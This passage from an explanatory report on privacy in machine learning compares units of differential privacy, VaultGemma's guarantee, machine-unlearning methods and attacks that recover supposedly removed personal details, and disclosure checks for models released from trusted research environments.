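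The table shows how much performance a small version of GPT-2 lost when fine-tuned with the first method, with k at 10. Performance is measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Data and unit of protection | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, by sender | 35.23 | 31.45 | 28.51 | 19.53 |
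| Book summaries, by book | 27.31 | 27.15 | 27.00 | 25.62 |

Performance fell substantially on the emails and only slightly on the summaries. Discarding data reduces performance even without noise. Keeping only two emails per sender instead of ten raised the perplexity from 19.53 to 23.00.

### Emails that other people wrote

Treating the sender as the user gives the woman's address the full user-level guarantee only if she wrote the emails herself. If five colleagues wrote ten emails each, her address appears in five users' data, so a user-level epsilon of 1 becomes 5 for her. If 50 people wrote one email each, user-level protection is no stronger for her than protection per email.

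*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. In its example, Alice emails Bob to wish him a good recovery from surgery. The email reveals something about Bob, but a system that assigns each email to its sender protects only Alice. The paper instead assigns each email to its sender and every recipient. Two datasets are then neighbours if they differ only in the text of some or all of the emails that one person sent or received.

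To train a model this way, the developer first chooses a subset of emails in which no person is involved in more than k emails, then runs DP-SGD with enough noise to protect groups of k emails. Finding the largest such subset is computationally intractable in general, because each email can count toward several people's limits. Ganesh and colleagues instead start with the emails that involve the fewest people and accept each one unless it would put somebody over the limit.

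In a test on scientific abstracts, with each abstract assigned to all its authors, the shortcut selected about 98.7 per cent as many examples as the best possible choice. But with the limit k set to 2, only 370,019 of about 1.7 million training abstracts remained. The selection also favoured papers with few authors, which made the model noticeably worse than one trained on a random subset of the same size.

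This would protect the woman's address in every email she sent or received, but not in emails between colleagues who discussed it without copying her in. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives a real example from the Enron emails, in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. The paper describes an ideal of "secret-level" protection, which would cover a piece of private information wherever it appeared. It adds that a developer would need to know where each secret begins and ends to provide this, and that differential privacy is useful partly because it avoids this problem.

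The company could try to get closer to this ideal by assigning each email to everyone that email mentions. However, Ganesh and colleagues' guarantee requires the developer to select emails without looking at their content, so assigning them by content would need a new privacy argument. The company would also have to find every mention of the woman, and if it could do that reliably, it could remove her address before training.

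### Protecting attributes, labels or facts about a dataset

The unit of privacy can also be smaller than a record. Ghazi and colleagues study per-attribute differential privacy, which compares datasets that differ in one attribute of one person. If each attribute has an epsilon of ε₀, a record with d attributes has an epsilon of at most d × ε₀. In case A, each record has four attributes (age, sex, postcode and diagnosis), so an epsilon of 0.5 per attribute gives the whole record an epsilon of at most 2.

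The advantage is that a developer can report a small epsilon for a single sensitive fact even if the epsilon for the whole record is large. Accuracy also improves greatly for some tasks. When Ghazi and colleagues counted how often each combination of d yes-or-no attributes occurred, their method's error grew with the logarithm of d, whereas under ordinary differential privacy without a delta it grows in proportion to d.

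Per-attribute protection is weaker if several attributes reveal the same fact. If the hospital's records also listed medication, an outsider could infer the diagnosis from either column, so the relevant epsilon would be 2 × ε₀. It is also limited to one person's record, so it doesn't further protect an address that appears in 50 emails from other people or the diagnosis that the 12 men share.

Label differential privacy protects only the value a model learns to predict and treats everything else as public. In case A, it would protect each man's diagnosis but not his age or postcode. The definition Ghazi and colleagues use can also protect chosen features and leave the rest unprotected. Both requirements are weaker than protecting the whole record, so they never need more noise, but the developer has to know which columns are sensitive. Protecting only labels makes little sense for a text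 generator, because each word of the address is a label when the model predicts it and a feature when the model predicts the next word.

Zhang and colleagues' attribute privacy is the only one of these definitions that aims to hide a fact about a whole dataset. The developer first lists the secrets, such as whether more or less than a tenth of a hospital's patients have a disease. Each output must then be almost equally likely whichever of these possibilities is true:

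P(M(X) ∈ S given secret a) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X) ∈ S given secret b) + δ

One version hides a property of the particular dataset, and another hides a property of the population it came from. The hospital in case A could add a column marking the diagnosed men in the group and designate its total as secret. This would hide the cluster from both outsiders and researchers.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data arose, which ordinary differential privacy doesn't need. The general method for achieving it may require exponentially many calculations. Zhang and colleagues offer faster methods for special cases, such as averages of normally distributed data. They also assume that records are independent, which is clearly false of 50 emails that repeat one address.

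| What the guarantee protects | Does it cover an address that other people wrote down? |
|---|---|
| One email | Only weakly if many emails contain it |
| All emails from one sender | Only weakly if many senders wrote it |
| All emails a person sent or received | Yes, if she was the sender or a recipient of each one |
| One attribute of one record | Only weakly if many records contain it |
| Labels only | Not in a text generator |
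| A fact about the whole dataset | Not with the existing methods, which assume independent records |

### VaultGemma's guarantee

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together.

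Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the accompanying announcement, *VaultGemma*, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it. The first claim is slightly overstated, since an epsilon of 2 still allows an outsider's odds to rise by a factor of up to 7.4. They also say that user-level protection would be a better choice where developers can clearly link data to users.

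Repetition weakened the guarantee even for some single documents. Google's sampling could put one document into the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, the general formula gives an epsilon of 14. An address in 13 sequences would have an epsilon of 26 and a delta above 1, so the formula would guarantee nothing for it.

Google tested whether the model could complete about a million passages from its training data. It found no memorised text, but found some in every earlier Gemma model it tested, all trained without differential privacy.

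Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that random samples mostly contain text that occurs once, which models rarely memorise. They therefore used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma2-2B, a larger model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent.

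Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they could not tell how often it contained each passage. Their comparison also does not separate the effect of privacy from that of model size. Even so, the result is what we would expect from the guarantee. Noisy training reduces memorisation of repeated text but does not prevent it.

They also asked the model for the contact details of people with common names. In 2 of 200 attempts, it gave details that matched a real person. They don't treat this as evidence of memorisation, since they couldn't check whether those details were in the training data.

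### Mixed units and clearer reporting

*Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) lets each record and each user have a separate epsilon and enforces both at once. For example, a bank might want stricter protection for a large cash deposit than for a coffee purchase, and some customers need stricter protection overall.

One step in Ding and colleagues' method removes a user's records until the epsilons of the rest add up to no more than the user's own epsilon. If the woman in case B had written all 50 emails, with an epsilon of 0.1 for each email and 1 for her as a user, this step would keep at most ten. The researchers report much smaller errors than earlier methods for counts, sums and maximums, but did not train any models. They also assume that each record has one owner and leave jointly owned records to future work, so their method doesn't cover an address in other people's emails.

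Terada and colleagues show that a single pair of epsilon and delta can make a guarantee look much weaker than it is. They consider an attacker trying to tell which of two neighbouring datasets was used. For a given false-positive rate, the guarantee limits the attacker's true-positive rate. Their "operationally equivalent" epsilon is the one that would give the same limit under differential privacy without a delta. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the epsilon of 19.61 that the Census Bureau announced for its 2020 redistricting data becomes 2.94.

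The same approach gives a more realistic estimate of the effect of repetition. Suppose a company publishes one total with Gaussian noise, and each email has a μ of 0.05. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an attacker can detect a change in one email at most 5.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance and equivalent to an epsilon of 0.1. Changing 50 emails can shift the total 50 times as far, so μ becomes 2.5. At the same false-positive rate, the attacker can then detect the change up to 80 per cent of the time, equivalent to an epsilon of 2.8. This is lower than the epsilon of 5 from the general rule, but still high enough for the attacker to detect the change most of the time.

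Terada and colleagues add that a developer can choose a larger delta to lower the reported epsilon, which makes the same guarantee look stronger. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that the US standards agency NIST asks developers to report the original parameters, because converting between versions of differential privacy loses precision. Readers also need to know which unit the epsilon applies to, since an epsilon of 2 per sequence is a very different guarantee from an epsilon of 2 per person.

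### Can developers afford a meaningful epsilon?

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* argues that differential privacy with a small epsilon reduces accuracy too much, while a large epsilon guarantees so little that the developer still has to test the result for leaks. Avoiding such tests was supposed to be the method's main attraction. The paper also objects that the method usually adds noise to protect every record, including those with common values that were never at much risk.

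Differential privacy makes models less accurate. Cyffers, who defends it, reports that an image classifier with an epsilon of 8 was right 39.2 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with about 90 per cent for the best ordinary models. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 and a similar-sized Gemma model without differential privacy scored 39.8. According to the technical report, VaultGemma performs about as well overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma's statements were less accurate than the other Gemma model's on all three subjects it tested. On science, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent for factual accuracy and the other model scored 50.4 per cent.

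Some of this loss may be hard to avoid. A guarantee that stops a model from learning a private fact from one sequence also stops it from learning an obscure historical fact that way, because the noise doesn't depend on what the text is about.

Cyffers replies that epsilon is hard to choose because privacy risk is hard to measure, and that any rigorous alternative faces the same difficulty. Many alternatives also lack basic properties of differential privacy, such as a known limit on the total privacy loss when the same data is released more than once. For example, two releases can each satisfy k-anonymity and still identify someone when combined.

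She also argues that a large epsilon may be less worrying than it looks when a secret has many possible values. With two possible answers, an epsilon of 1.1 lets a respondent give the true answer 75 per cent of the time. The same 75 per cent requires an epsilon of about 9.3 with 3,790 possible answers, and about 18 with 30 million possible addresses. This supports the earlier result that an epsilon of 5 protects the woman's address from someone who has no idea where she lives. The same epsilon gives much less protection to someone whose stalker already knows her street, or to a patient with a yes-or-no diagnosis.

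Cyffers makes a good case against replacing differential privacy with a method that has no guarantee. But private models still lose accuracy, and the critics are right that a developer who uses a large epsilon should also test for leaks. Cyffers herself counts the growing research on such tests among the advantages of differential privacy.

Whichever side is right about the size of epsilon, the company in case B still has to decide before training which unit epsilon should apply to. If it protects single emails and later discovers that 50 of them contain the woman's address, it can calculate how weak her guarantee is, but it can't strengthen the guarantee without retraining the model.

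## Can feature unlearning remove a repeated value after training?

Suppose the company in case B has already trained its text generator when it discovers the woman's address in 50 emails. It can remove the address from the emails and retrain from scratch, but that may be expensive, and the company may no longer have all the emails. Since about 2015, computer scientists working on machine unlearning have looked for cheaper ways to make a trained model resemble a retrained one. The early methods deleted whole records. Warnecke and colleagues then proposed the first method for features and labels, which lets a developer correct one value wherever it occurs and keep the rest of each record.

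### Deleting whole records

SISA, a record-level method from 2021, divides the training data at random into parts called shards. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models vote on the answer. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the original work.

Little of this saving remains if a value recurs. Warnecke and colleagues calculate the probability that n records, scattered at random, affect all s shards. Their formula is equivalent to:

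P = Σ (−1)^i × C(s, i) × (1 − i/s)^n, summed from i = 0 to s

C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the s shards. The term for i = 1 subtracts the chance that a shard escapes, and the later terms correct for outcomes counted more than once.

| Affected records | Shards to retrain, on average (of 20) | Chance that all 20 are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 12 | 9.2 | 0% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 16% |
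| 150 | 19.99 | 99% |

The woman's 50 emails would reach every shard about one time in six, and otherwise the company would still usually have to retrain at least 17 of the 20 models. It could avoid this by putting all the emails that mention her address in one shard, if it knew before training that it would have to remove the address.

Deleting the records would lose little other information in case B, where the 50 emails are 0.5 per cent of the data. In case A, deleting the 12 men would remove 40 per cent of the patients with the diagnosis. Warnecke and colleagues give a more extreme example, a spam filter trained on 33,716 emails. Deleting every email that contained any of 32 personal names would have removed about 65 per cent of the emails.

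### Replacing a value with a single update

Warnecke and colleagues instead estimate how the parameters would have differed if the affected records had contained other values. Let Z be the affected records and Z̃ the same records after correction. In case B, Z̃ would contain the 50 emails with other text in place of the address. The method calculates a change Δ and adds it to the trained parameters θ*. The simpler version is the first-order update:

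Δ = −τ × [Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

The first sum runs over the corrected records and the second over the originals. Because each gradient ∇ℓ points towards higher loss, the update makes the corrected text more likely and the original text less likely. The words before the address are the same in both versions, so their gradients cancel.

The constant τ, the unlearning rate, sets the size of the step. The developer has to find a suitable value by trial, using some measure of whether the information has gone. The second-order update doesn't need this constant:

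Δ = −H⁻¹ × [Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around θ*. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step longer in directions where the loss curves gently and shorter where it curves sharply. A model with 3.3 million parameters has a Hessian with about 11 trillion entries, so for neural networks Warnecke and colleagues approximate the result without storing the table.

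The earlier one-parameter version of case A shows how accurate the second-order update is. That model gave each of the 12 diagnosed men an 85 per cent chance of having the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital finds and corrects some mistaken diagnoses. Each correction changes the sum of gradients by exactly 1, and the Hessian is about 2.5, so the update lowers the parameter w by about 0.4 per correction.

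| Diagnoses corrected | Model's probability after the update | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| 6 | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 4.6% | 14.7% |

The update is almost right for one correction but overshoots badly for six, because it uses the curvature at the old value of w, which becomes a poor approximation as w moves further away.

### Certified unlearning

For some models, Warnecke and colleagues can prove that the result is close to retraining. An unlearning method is ε-certified if, for every set T of possible models:

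e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model ∈ T) / P(retrained model ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

This resembles the definition of differential privacy, but it compares an unlearned model with one retrained on the corrected data. The proof requires a strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point. Logistic regression can meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't.

At the lowest point the gradient is zero, so the length of the gradient after an update (the gradient residual) shows how far the model still is from a retrained one. The developer hides this remaining difference by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. A larger possible residual requires more noise for the same ε. If k records change, the residual is at most:

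First-order update: (1 + τγn) × γ_z × M × k

Second-order update: (γ_z² × γ″ / λ²) × M² × k²

Here n is the number of training records, M is the total size of the changes to the features, and λ is the strength of the regulariser. The three γ constants limit how abruptly the gradients and the curvature can change. With everything else fixed, going from one affected record to 50 multiplies the first limit by 50 and the second by 2,500. (The printed proof of the second limit appears to omit a factor of n, but this would not alter the comparison.)

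These are worst cases. In the spam experiment, the second-order update left smaller residuals than the first-order one. A developer can also split the work into batches. Ten second-order updates of five records each have a combined limit of 10 × 5² = 250 units, compared with 50² = 2,500 for a single update of all 50, though they take ten times as long.

The noise can reduce accuracy. In one set of tests, the spam filter was 99.2 per cent accurate with the least noise, 95.9 per cent with 100 times as much and 66.5 per cent with 10,000 times as much.

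Warnecke and colleagues observe that differential privacy is sufficient for certified unlearning. If training gives almost the same distribution of models with the original record as with the corrected one, the developer can leave the model unchanged and still meet the definition of certified unlearning. But they define differential privacy for datasets that differ in one record, so the guarantee weakens when more records change. With an epsilon of 0.1 per email, group privacy gives the unchanged model an epsilon of only 5 if all 50 emails change. They also found that their updates kept the model's performance much closer to a retrained model's than differential privacy alone did.

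A certificate gives no more protection than retraining would. In case A, even perfect retraining would not hide the diagnosis of a man who asked the hospital to delete his record. The certificate also does not protect against someone who kept the old model and compares it with the new one.

### The telephone-number experiment

Text generators have no such guarantee, so Warnecke and colleagues tested their method experimentally. They trained a small neural network on *Alice in Wonderland* after inserting a sentence in which Alice gives her telephone number. The number had 5, 10, 15 or 20 digits, and they repeated the sentence until it affected 200 to 2,000 training points. When they gave the trained model the start of the sentence, the number was the most likely continuation.

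They then replaced the digits with a phrase of the same length, such as "under the mouse" for 15 digits, and applied each update. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model with one more pass through the corrected text. They measured the result by exposure, which indicates how highly the model ranks the true number among all possible numbers.

| Digits | Highest possible exposure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After either update |
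|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 43 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 70 | 31 | 0 |
| 15 | 49.8 | 109 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 66.4 | 99 | 57 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the corrected text often left the number extractable, and the results varied widely with the order of the training data. The corrected text omitted the number, but training on it didn't specifically push the model away from the number, as the unlearning updates do. After those updates, the model completed the sentence with other words in the style of the book rather than simply repeating the replacement phrase.

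The first-order update was about 1,000 times faster than retraining. The second-order update was 28 times faster, even though it ran on an ordinary processor and retraining used a graphics card. SISA saved no time because the number was in every shard, and its separate models produced poor text when they voted on each character. The first-order update reduced accuracy only slightly when fewer than 1,000 points changed. Beyond that, accuracy gradually fell with both updates.

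### Why the exposures are impossibly high

Every figure for the original model is above the highest possible exposure. For five digits, it is 43 bits, against a ceiling of 16.6.

This is because Warnecke and colleagues estimated the rank instead of counting it. For the 15-digit number, they scored 10 million of the 10¹⁵ candidates, fitted a smooth curve to the scores, and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond the true number's score. Carlini and colleagues, who devised this shortcut, warn that the estimate "has no upper bound". The curve's tail never ends, so the area beyond a score can be far smaller than one candidate's share. For a number with only 100,000 candidates, an estimate of 43 bits, or one in about 9 trillion, means that the model scored the true number far better than all the others.

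The zeros could also help someone recover the removed number. They mean that the true number ranks last, whereas it could rank anywhere in a model that had never seen it. Warnecke and colleagues report exposures below 0.001 after their updates, which would put the number in the last 0.07 per cent of the list, or among about 70 candidates if it has five digits. Someone who suspected that the company had removed a number could start guessing from the bottom. Warnecke and colleagues did not test this, and the figures depend on the same fitted curve. However, later researchers have used the idea successfully against language models.

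A better target is the score the number would have had if the model had never seen it. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data* (2024) proposes a version of exposure that makes this comparison with a reference model. If no reference model exists, the paper estimates the result from the model before and after unlearning. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar point about membership tests. An ordinary test checks whether a model trained on a record, but a test of unlearning has to distinguish a model that unlearned the record from one that never saw it.

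Warnecke and colleagues also used exposure to choose the best of three replacement phrases, and proposed using it to set the unlearning rate. Low exposure after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence of removal than a low score on a separate test would be.

### The limits Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge

The method can't find leaks, so the company has to know that the address is a problem and locate every copy, including any with an abbreviated street name or a typing error. Warnecke and colleagues don't provide a way to do this.

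They also say their method can handle hundreds of sensitive features and thousands of labels, but not changes to millions of data points. In a test on 50,000 images, neither update adequately repaired the damage from 10,000 wrong labels. They consider it impossible for a method to make changes of any size, because it would amount to a general replacement for training.

Fifty emails are well within the range they tested. But their text generator had 3.3 million parameters and was trained on one book, so the results don't establish that a single update would work on a modern language model.

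### Removing a feature everywhere

Later researchers extended feature unlearning to data that isn't arranged in columns, such as photographs. *Don't Forget Too Much* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never seen a chosen feature in any training record. The feature might be skin colour in a model that recognises gender from photographs. Deleting every photograph that shows skin colour to remove that feature would leave nothing to train on.

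If the dataset records the feature, Xu and colleagues train three models together. A "remover" masks part of each image, an adversary predicts the feature from what is left, and the original model performs its normal task on the same masked image. The remover learns to prevent the adversary from predicting the feature while keeping what the original model needs. Xu and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on the masked images. If the dataset doesn't record the feature, they train one layer of the network to separate different visual patterns, filter out the unwanted ones, and fine-tune the model on the result.

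*Unlearning to Protect* (Hasan and Alam, 2026) applies a much simpler method to a model that detects malicious network traffic. The method sets the weights of a chosen input to zero, so the model can no longer use that input. Hasan and Alam report that they can restore the input with a negligible loss of performance. That may help an engineer who removes the wrong input, but a developer who keeps the old weights in order to restore it hasn't erased what the model learned.

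Setting an input's weights to zero also differs from retraining, because the other weights keep the values they learned when the model could use that input. When Warnecke and colleagues removed 32 names from a spam filter, its accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent to 97.4 with zeroed weights, 97.9 with the second-order update and 98.2 with retraining.

### Personal details in large language models

A personal detail in a large language model has no input column that a developer could switch off. Most unlearning methods continue training the model on the details it should forget. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise the loss on those details, which is half of what Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update does. Other methods train the model to refuse or to give a different answer, and some alter its inner layers directly. Developers often train on other text at the same time to preserve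 the model's general abilities.

Researchers soon began to doubt the tests these methods passed (*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, 2025). A model may still contain an address that it no longer gives when asked. Two studies from 2026 looked for personal details that unlearning had supposedly removed from models.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorised every detail. Each detail appeared in four differently worded questions, so the data resembled case B on a small scale. They then used five unlearning methods to remove one detail about each of a few people from the models.

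The attacker can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Because gradient ascent makes the true answer unlikely, the attacker chooses the least likely token that fits the format. For a Canadian postcode, this means the least likely letter, then the least likely digit, and so on. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered ordinary questions about postcodes with nonsense, but this attack recovered about 97 per cent of the characters. That test covered only five people's postcodes. The attack made no difference on a model that had never trained on those postcodes.

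An even simpler attack worked on models that had learned to refuse. It chose the most likely token in the right format, and the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.03 for year of birth and from 0.85 to 0.10 for blood type. One method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resisted such attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. Hu and colleagues found that settings which made information harder to recover often damaged the model's other abilities.

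Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 unlearning methods on real personal details from the Enron emails. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on emails and news articles, then used each method to try to remove some of the details. They asked the model for the details directly, then with a few example answers in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table shows how many of the details they recovered when each method was applied to 20 per cent of them. The last column shows how well the model could still answer questions about the news articles.

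| Model | Direct question | With examples | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Trained to prefer another answer (DPO) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Changed inner layers (RMU) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Retrained without the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

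All four methods look successful when tested only with direct questions. But fine-tuning restored most of what the original model could reveal, except in the model treated with RMU, which had lost much of its ability to answer questions about the news. Other methods performed badly even on direct questions. After treatment with one that assigned random answers to the questions, the model revealed 40.7 per cent of the details, far more than the original.

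The retrained model's 13.1 per cent is the right baseline, because fine-tuning can also help a model guess an email address from a name. The comparison isn't quite equal, since Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the gradient-ascent, DPO and RMU models for ten passes and the retrained one for three. The NPO model also had three passes, and its recovery rate was 92 per cent of the way from the retrained model's rate to the original's. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to most of these methods mainly changing the last few layers and leaving earlier ones almost as they were.

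The methods also affected details that the researchers had not marked for removal. After one version of gradient ascent, for example, fine-tuning recovered 53.1 per cent of the marked details and 53.3 per cent of the others. An unmarked detail was more likely to be suppressed if it had changed the parameters in a similar direction to the marked ones during training. Whether two people had emailed each other made no difference. Borkar and colleagues had found that deleting some addresses and retraining could expose others, so the company should retest other people's details whichever approach it takes.

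Chen and colleagues tried two improvements. One picked the details whose gradients were most typical, and the other forced changes in several layers. Recovery after fine-tuning fell to about 32 per cent with the first and 30 per cent with the second, both still more than twice the retrained baseline. The second kept the model much more useful than RMU did.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

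*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) explains how an unlearned model can produce the same output as a retrained one but differ internally. Suppose each model multiplies an internal feature by a final weight. If the retrained model has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, and the unlearned model has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, both output 2.

If someone then trains only the final weight for one step, the weight changes in proportion to the feature. The feature multiplies that change, so the output changes in proportion to the feature squared. If the retrained model's output falls by 0.4, the unlearned model's falls by 0.1. Dolgova and colleagues prove the general result for models with many features. This result helps explain why a model can pass a test immediately after unlearning and then reveal information after a little more training.

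They also show that unlearning sometimes requires a model to learn something new. In their example, a simple shortcut predicts the right answer for every record, while a more complex pattern predicts the right answer for most records but the wrong one for a small group, and the two effects cancel out. A model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Once the small group is removed, a retrained model relies mainly on the complex pattern. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between the two, but it can take almost as long as retraining. Training on random labels never reaches it, even with further training on the remaining data.

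An experiment with image classifiers tested eight methods for unlearning 20 per cent of the training data, then reused the models' internal features to recognise flowers. A model retrained without that data was right 90.3 per cent of the time and the original 89.7 per cent, while the unlearned models ranged from 75.5 to 89.7 per cent. On the flower images, all eight unlearned models were missing more of the retrained model's features than the original was. The experiment did not test personal details, but it is evidence against judging any unlearning method by its immediate outputs alone.

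By late 2026, researchers had methods that stop a language model from answering direct questions about a detail. None of the methods in these studies matched retraining in both resistance to recovery and the usefulness of the resulting model. How much this matters depends on what access outsiders have to the model. Hu and colleagues' attacker needs the model's token probabilities, and Chen and colleagues' strongest attack requires fine-tuning, which some companies offer to customers even when they keep the parameters private. If outsiders can only ask the company's generator for text, suppressing the address may be a reasonable temporary measure.

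Retraining may also take less computation than the term suggests. Both studies retrained their models by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the details in question. The company can do the same if it fine-tuned an existing model on its 10,000 emails and still has the original model and the emails. It would need to retrain from scratch only if the address was also in the data used to build the original model.

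### Which kind of unlearning could help in case A?

A developer can remove a column, replace a value or break an association. These have different effects in cases A and B.

| Change | Case A: a diagnosis shared by 12 men | Case B: an address in 50 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a column | Possible for postcode, but hides the cluster | Not possible, because the address is part of the text |
| Replace a value | Changing true diagnoses falsifies the data, but wider age bands are possible | Suitable if the company finds every copy |
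| Break an association | The model gives the men a wider group's rate | The woman's name no longer leads to her address |

The hospital can't remove the diagnosis column, because the model predicts it, but it could remove the postcode. If the hospital had 60 male patients aged 40 to 44 across all postcodes, 14 of them with the diagnosis, a retrained model would give each of the 12 men a 23 per cent chance of having it.

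It could also use Warnecke and colleagues' method to replace ages instead of diagnoses. If it replaced the ages of the 40 men aged 35 to 49 in the postcode with a single band, a model retrained on the changed records would give each man a 35 per cent chance, as in the coarsened table. The method's update would only approximate that retrained model, and the error could be large with 40 affected records.

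The hospital could break the association without changing the records by training the model to predict 35 per cent for the whole band. Xu and colleagues' adversarial training might achieve something similar by hiding whether a patient belongs to the narrower group. None of these studies tested a pattern like this one, in which the sensitive fact about each man is also what researchers want to find.

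The hospital probably doesn't need unlearning, because it can widen the age bands and train the model again. Warnecke and colleagues retrained a logistic regression on 768 diabetes records in less than 7 milliseconds, and the hospital has 1,000 records and a similar model.

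## How is a trained model checked before release?

If the hospital in case A retrains its model with wider age bands, someone still has to decide whether the new model is safe to release. Organisations that let researchers analyse confidential records already make this decision for tables and graphs, and some now make it for models.

### Secure research environments

A trusted research environment (TRE), also called a safe haven or secure data environment, is a computing platform where approved researchers can analyse confidential records but cannot take copies away. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Scotland's safe havens, where researchers work with health records. Staff check every result before it leaves, a step that some operators call an airlock.

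TREs usually organise their safeguards under a framework called the Five Safes.

| Safeguard | What the TRE does |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Approves only appropriate uses that benefit the public |
| Safe people | Trains researchers and makes them promise not to identify anyone |
| Safe data | Removes names and provides only the records a project needs |
| Safe settings | Prevents unauthorised access and copying |
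| Safe outputs | Checks results for disclosure before releasing them |

Controls on people and settings protect records only while the records are inside the TRE. Once a result is public, anyone can study it, so the output check has to protect people from unvetted readers.

### Why a model is harder to check than a table

A checker can notice the zero in case A's four-cell table by reading it, but a trained model may be a file of millions of parameters that no person can read.

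TREs usually treat regression coefficients as "safe statistics", which need little checking because each one summarises many records. Trained models also consist of estimated parameters, but Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, give several reasons to check them more closely. Developers design these models to make accurate predictions about individuals, whereas statisticians mostly use regressions to study general relationships. A model with more parameters is also more likely to reveal information about somebody. And some types, such as support vector machines, keep some of the training records in the model file, so releasing the model releases those records.

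A researcher could also hide data in the model file on purpose. Ritchie and colleagues say there is no evidence that TRE users do this. But they think models make it more tempting, because a whole medical image is worth more to a thief than one figure in a table.

Staff also lack an agreed definition of what they are looking for. A decision tree, for example, sorts records into final groups, called leaves, by applying a series of tests to each record. A large tree may have many leaves in which everyone has the same outcome. Ritchie and colleagues call it "an unresolved issue" whether any one of these disclosures matters when there are so many. Krueger, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical disclosure controls for machine learning models*, had also concluded that it was uncertain what counts as disclosive in a model.

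Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 TREs in the UK and six elsewhere, and found that none had mature processes for checking models. However, researchers ask to release far fewer models than tables, so a TRE can review each model at length.

### The GRAIMatter recommendations

A UK project called GRAIMatter set out to fill this gap. Its report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), describes two ways to protect people. With "model disclosure controls", the TRE makes sure the model itself is safe enough for anyone to have. With "model query controls", someone keeps the model on a secure server or inside other software and limits who can query it and how often.

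Query limits would not protect the men in case A, because an outsider needs only one query to get a man's diagnosis. Allowing only the hospital's own doctors to use the model would help more.

The report makes 13 main recommendations, which cover a project from start to finish:

- **Before training**, the TRE and the researchers agree on a method and its cost, and ethics committees consider the added risk. The TRE also sets aside some records that the researchers never see.
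- **During training**, researchers use differential privacy or aggregated data for models that store records or have enough parameters to memorise them.
- **Before release**, staff read the code and check the file's type and size, since a file as large as the dataset could contain all of it. They then simulate attacks, using both the training records and the records they set aside.
- **After release**, the TRE lists the model in a public register, and users accept a licence that forbids them to extract personal data.

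DARE UK did not expect any TRE to adopt all of this. The project had analysed worst cases, and it expected trials to show which measures were necessary.

The most visible result since then is software from a follow-on project, SACRO, that partly automates the checking of research results, including tables and regressions. A companion package for checking models, SACRO-ML, has reached version 1.4.0 and now has better support for models built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

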